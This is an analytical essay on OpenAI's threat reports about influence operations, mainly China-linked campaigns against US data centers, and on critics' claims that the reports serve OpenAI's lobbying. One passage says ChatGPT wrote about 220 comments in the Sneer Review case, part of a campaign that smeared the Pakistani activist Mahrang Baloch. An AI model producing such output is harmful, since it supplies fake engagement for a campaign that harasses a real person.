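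X could settle that by sharing the data, as it did when it was Twitter. In 2022, it gave outside researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at that year's midterm elections. It is not unusual for an influence operation to have almost no audience. Renée DiResta, who worked on the analysis at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that 592,333 of the 705,864 tweets, or 84 percent, got no likes.

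Some influence campaigns do reach real users. Graphika, a social media analysis company, linked 119 fake accounts on ten platforms to Spamouflage, with posts on subjects that included AI and data centers. Graphika's *The #Americans*, published on 30 October, describes three further sets of accounts, some posing as American voters before the 2026 midterms. Most of the engagement came from inside the networks, but one account regularly drew real users, and the operators seemed to have taken over another with more than 200,000 followers. The report's key findings are about elections and divisive politics, not data centers, but they are still a reason not to assume that the next campaign will fail like this one.

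Foreign governments also criticise American data centers openly. Alethea's *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026) counted roughly 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media in the first half of the year, or about four a day. Alethea, which sells intelligence on such risks to companies, described the opposition itself as homegrown. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, examined Alethea's examples and found that nearly all translated, reposted or reworked American journalism and research, often for audiences outside the United States. Alethea told Richards that it had not tried to measure impact.

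The polls are hard to reconcile with the idea that China caused much of the opposition. Roth (2026), in *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms*, cites a March Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, opposed a data center where they live. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* reports that a University of Pennsylvania survey put local opposition at 61 percent in early August, up 12 points from February and March. That rise came after the posts Linvill found.

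Opposition is lower in other polls. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* cites a Harvard/MIT poll with 32 percent opposed and 40 percent in favour. Even 32 percent is tens of millions of people, far more than 90 posts without an audience could have persuaded. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, froze data center construction in his state in August. He said China was trying to influence the debate, but that he had acted because of what his constituents told him.

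### Was the report convenient for OpenAI?

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Adds Fuel to Republican Drive to Label Anti-Data Center Movement* called OpenAI's report a "considerable boon" for Republicans who wanted to blame foreigners for the backlash, and a "convenient narrative" for developers facing local opposition. The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) described the timing as convenient because OpenAI was pushing hard for new data centers. Samuel Woolley, who studies propaganda at the University of Pittsburgh, said that every report he had seen on Chinese data center propaganda came from a big technology company with a "vested interest". Reports by Alethea and Graphika are exceptions, though Alethea has services to sell.

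The report's date is weak evidence of a political motive. OpenAI had published threat reports in February, June and October 2025 and in February 2026, so another was due in June. Industry groups were also blaming China for the opposition before OpenAI's report, as Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported on 5 June.

The choice of subject is more telling. Earlier editions covered many kinds of misuse from several countries, but this edition covered only two small campaigns against American technology policy and OpenAI's reputation. An innocent explanation could be that the subject was new, since an OpenAI official told reporters that the company had not previously seen a China-linked operation use its models to interfere in the data center debate. Still, a company that wasn't building data centers might have given a Category 1 operation only a few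 pages in a longer report.

OpenAI's Ben Nimmo answered the charge that the report cast suspicion on real grievances. "The debate existed already," he told reporters, and the operation was China "trying to interfere in it". The report also calls the debate legitimate. OpenAI did not say that China had created the opposition, so critics who suggest it did are being unfair.

Nimmo's answer doesn't address how others would use the report. Within two days of the report's release, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that it would fuel claims of foreign meddling, and Gooden and Rosen proved them right. The report probably had a modest effect on Congress, because Guthrie and Cotton made their requests without it and most of the allegations about American groups came from Lyman's work.

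Those allegations can hurt people. Kevin O'Leary, the lead investor in a planned Utah data center, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that protest organisers were proxies for the Chinese government. He later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation lawsuit, Richards writes. O'Leary made his claim before OpenAI published its report, but OpenAI knew by June that such accusations were circulating and could have said plainly whether it had found any connection between the operators and American campaigners.

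## Are critics right that the reports serve OpenAI's lobbying?

The complaint that OpenAI's threat reports serve its lobbying predates the dispute over data centers. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made it at length in the summer of 2025 in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post in the newsletter of her podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She was responding to an NPR story about the June 2025 threat report, and wrote that the story's only sources were Ben Nimmo and OpenAI's own reports. On the published evidence, she is largely right about how OpenAI framed its reports that year. But the cases in the reports hold up fairly well, and outside the June 2026 edition there is little sign that OpenAI chose them to suit its lobbying.

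### Bender's argument

Bender's first argument was that the reports support lobbying against regulation. She wrote that lobbyists often argue rules would make it harder for American companies to compete with China, and that stories about Chinese misuse of ChatGPT cast China, and Chinese people generally, as the enemy. The reports are more careful, since many of the victims they describe are Chinese dissidents or Uyghurs, but a reader who sees only a headline about China and ChatGPT will not learn this.

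She also argued that the reports shift blame from OpenAI to its users. She rejected the excuse that DeepSeek or someone else would have supplied the same technology, because OpenAI had pushed the rest of the industry into releasing it. OpenAI had also declined to watermark its text, although watermarks would make machine-written propaganda easier to spot.

The critics are partly right. OpenAI does disclose ugly uses of its product. In a June 2025 case named Sneer Review, operators probably in China posted a video falsely accusing the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film, then used ChatGPT to write 220 comments about it. The video displayed 199 comments, so most of the visible reaction was probably fake. But OpenAI did not discuss why its model had written them. Other findings make the product look good. OpenAI repeatedly concludes that hackers gained nothing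 from ChatGPT that they could not have got elsewhere, and in its October 2025 report it estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it.

Bender's complaint about other harms applies less clearly to the reports. She asked why propaganda from China, Russia and Iran should get the attention when Americans also use synthetic text for fraud, and when ChatGPT seems to worsen some people's mental health crises. Threat reports cover people who abuse a service, so they would not normally include harm the service does to its own users. OpenAI's reports also contain plenty about fraud. Still, OpenAI has not traced any case it has published since February 2025 mainly to operators in the United States, which is surprising given how many ChatGPT users the country has.

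Her last argument was that the reports normalise surveillance by a company that can monitor users without a warrant and answers to no voters. The reports support this argument, probably more than OpenAI intended. In February 2026, OpenAI wrote that some of the people behind a romance scam had identified themselves as scam workers in Cambodia, for instance by asking ChatGPT for tax advice and giving their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI's investigators evidently learn a lot from questions that have little to do with the offence.

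OpenAI also makes mistakes. Tencent News reported in November 2026 that the company banned a security researcher for "cyber abuse" over reverse engineering, then apologised and restored the account 11 days later. But the alternative is for OpenAI not to monitor its users, and Bender did not explain how it should then find people like those who harassed Baloch.

Critics who say the reports serve OpenAI's lobbying could mean that the findings are false, that OpenAI selects or times cases for effect, that it frames them politically, or that the reports help its lobbying whatever their purpose.

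### Are the findings false?

Bender did not accuse OpenAI of making anything up, but the Chinese government came closer to doing so. In June 2025, its foreign ministry said there was "no basis" for OpenAI's claims and that China had consistently opposed the misuse of AI, Tong reported for Reuters. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) quotes someone, presumably a Chinese official, who responded similarly to a later case, saying they were "not familiar" with the matter and did "not see any basis". In these quotations, neither speaker disputes a particular account or post, or accuses OpenAI of lobbying.

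Other organisations have supplied evidence for several cases. In October 2025, OpenAI described operators who used ChatGPT in Chinese to write phishing emails and develop malware. Their activity overlapped with that of groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity had reported on, and at least one operator had reportedly registered for ChatGPT with an email address that also sent phishing messages. Meta supplied the lead for Uncle Spam, an influence operation from China described in the June 2025 report.

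OpenAI has also corrected its assessment of the Russian operation Stop News. It had put the operation in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because Stop News seemed to have partnerships with British websites, but the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier treated the June 2025 edition as useful evidence and did not raise the lobbying charge. In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), he called such reports a "brief" window because he expected operators to move within a year to models running on their own machines. Some have, but OpenAI was still catching others on ChatGPT in October 2026.

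### The user tied to Chinese law enforcement

OpenAI's best evidence of a link to the Chinese state is in the February 2026 report. The company banned an account linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had used ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025, the user asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, because she had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved complaints from fake foreign residents and stirring up anger about US tariffs. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help.

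The status report mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Hardly anyone saw them, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views. Such a rare hashtag is unlikely to have appeared in both the status report and these posts by coincidence, however small their audience.

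Other prompts matched older campaigns. The user described a website that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Its name appears in the logo of a site that OpenAI linked to Spamouflage in 2024. The user also described fake obituaries and gravestone photos of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on such a campaign in 2023.

Other sources also link Chinese police to operations like these. Meta attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement in August 2023, and the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers that year of harassing dissidents through fake accounts. But neither confirms who this user was, and OpenAI did not publish how it made the connection. Someone who had read the news in 2023 could in principle have described the older campaigns without taking part in them, though the Takaichi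 hashtag is much harder to explain that way.

The larger claims, such as that one province had 300 operators and that operators posed as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, depend on the user's word. OpenAI wrote that it could not prove or disprove all of this. A unit reporting to its superiors has reasons to exaggerate, as the Peer Review vendor did. But the user also recorded that fewer than 150 of one unit's more than 50,000 posts had received more than 300 shares or comments, and someone trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent such a poor result.

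### Did OpenAI choose or time its cases for effect?

China dominates the reports only in June 2026. If OpenAI picked cases mainly to support its arguments about China, one would expect China to dominate the series as a whole.

| Report | Cases | China-origin | Other stated or suspected origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 8 | 2 | Cambodia, Ghana, Iran, North Korea |
| June 2025 | 10 | 4 | Cambodia, Iran, North Korea, Philippines, Russia |
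| October 2025 | 7 | 3 | Cambodia, Myanmar, Nigeria, Russia; Korean-speaking operators |
| February 2026 | 7 | 2 | Cambodia, Russia; one case across several countries |
| June 2026 | 2 | 2 | None |
| August 2026, scams | 1 | 0 | Cambodia |
| August 2026, influence operation | 1 | 0 | Russia |
| October 2026 | 2 | 0 | Iran, Russia |

These are counts of case-study headings, some of which cover several networks. The October 2025 figure for China includes the phishing case, whose operators seemed to serve Chinese intelligence needs. It also includes an operation called "Nine—emdash Line", because its name plays on China's nine-dash line claim in the South China Sea. The table omits a campaign to distil OpenAI's models, because Tencent News mentions OpenAI's post about it without giving an origin.

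China accounts for 13 of the 38 cases, about a third and more than any other country. Russia is second with about eight. Outsiders can't tell whether a third is too many, because they don't know how much of the misuse that OpenAI detects comes from China.

The reports after June 2026 are better evidence against deliberate selection. Congress was still arguing about Chinese influence and would have been receptive to another China case, but OpenAI published none. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* describes the disruption of a scam campaign in Poipet, Cambodia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed operators in Russia promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community.

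OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russians ran a fake research centre whose staff in Latin America apparently did not know who they were working for. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranians placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. OpenAI found that planting false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

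OpenAI has also exposed operators in countries friendly to Washington. Its May 2024 report, the subject of BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models*, included a case involving an Israeli firm. In June 2025, OpenAI linked Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, an American treaty ally, to thousands of social media comments, many of them praising President Marcos. A company that wanted only to alarm Washington about its rivals would have little reason to publish either case. OpenAI also identified Comm&Sense by name, but did not name the Chinese contractor in its June 2026 report.

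The charge about timing is weak too, because OpenAI published the reports every four months up to June 2026. The narrow subject of the June 2026 edition remains the best evidence for the critics.

### Is the framing political?

This part of the charge is largely true of the 2025 reports, which cite OpenAI's policy documents in passages that don't help readers understand threats such as phishing campaigns. The 2024 reports came out before the Economic Blueprint and the OSTP submission, so they could not cite either. The February 2025 report opens with the Blueprint and presents OpenAI's investigative tools as a way to protect "democratic AI" from authoritarian regimes. The June and October reports cite the OSTP submission instead. The October report cites it twice, the second time at the start of a section on China, where OpenAI adds that the country is making real progress on an "autocratic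 version of AI".

The introduction to OpenAI's February 2026 report no longer mentions democratic AI or a policy document. It moves from the company's mission to how operators combine AI with older tools. This report included the law enforcement case, so omitting the lobbyists' slogan would have been a strange choice if the report's purpose had been to supply them with material.

The slogan returned in June 2026, when OpenAI also warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics", an apparent play on the Communist Party's "socialism with Chinese characteristics". OpenAI meant the use of AI to watch and censor people and to control their public and private lives. That is a sweeping warning to base on two campaigns that hardly anyone noticed. In August, the introduction to the report on the Burke Institute returned to plain language.

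The reports have also appeared under different sections of OpenAI's website. OpenAI published all three 2025 editions under Global Affairs, the department whose head signed the policy submissions, and the February 2026 edition under Security. The June 2026 report and the August report on Russia were under Global Affairs again, and the October one was under Safety. One of the October 2025 cases also had its own page under Safety, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). These labels don't reliably show who runs the investigations, since the report on Russia was labeled Global Affairs but lacked the political language.

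There seems to be no public information on whether the Intelligence and Investigations team reports to Global Affairs. If it does, Bender's suspicion is more reasonable, because the same executive would be responsible for the findings and the lobbying. But policy staff could also write a report's introduction without having any say over the cases in it.

### Do the reports help the lobbying anyway?

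A report can help lobbyists even if nobody wrote it for them. OpenAI did not cite the threat reports in its main policy submissions, but others used them for advocacy in 2026. Rosen used the data center report against two sponsors of a moratorium, turning a finding about Chinese misuse into an argument against an American restriction on the industry, which is close to what Bender had predicted.

Her broader claim about regulation has less support. Moolenaar and Gooden, who cited the same report, wanted investigations into foreign influence, not weaker AI laws. The reports also document people using an American company's product for harassment, fraud and propaganda, which supporters of regulation could cite just as easily.

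OpenAI probably gains more in reputation. Bender objected that NPR's story let the company pose as the good guy, but how OpenAI comes across depends partly on the journalist. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* drew on OpenAI's own assessment when it reported that the data center campaign had achieved "basically nothing".

### What outsiders cannot check

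Nobody outside OpenAI can rule out biased selection, because the company decides which cases to publish. In October 2025, it wrote that its section on China was based on "a selection of our disruptions", but it did not explain how it chose them. Outsiders cannot tell by counting published cases whether investigators found American operations and left them out, or whether managers rejected a case that would have embarrassed a customer. There is no evidence that either happened.

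The published cases leave out the account data. Anyone can look up when a hashtag first appeared, but they have to trust OpenAI that a banned user mentioned it in a prompt and that OpenAI identified the user correctly. Other companies can check somewhat more. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for one of the Russian cases in the February 2026 report and banned the Facebook pages involved. But Meta sees only activity on its own platforms, not what people type into ChatGPT.

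Publishing the logs would expose private conversations, including those of anyone OpenAI had banned by mistake. Bender's worry about surveillance is therefore also a reason to leave some of the evidence unpublished.
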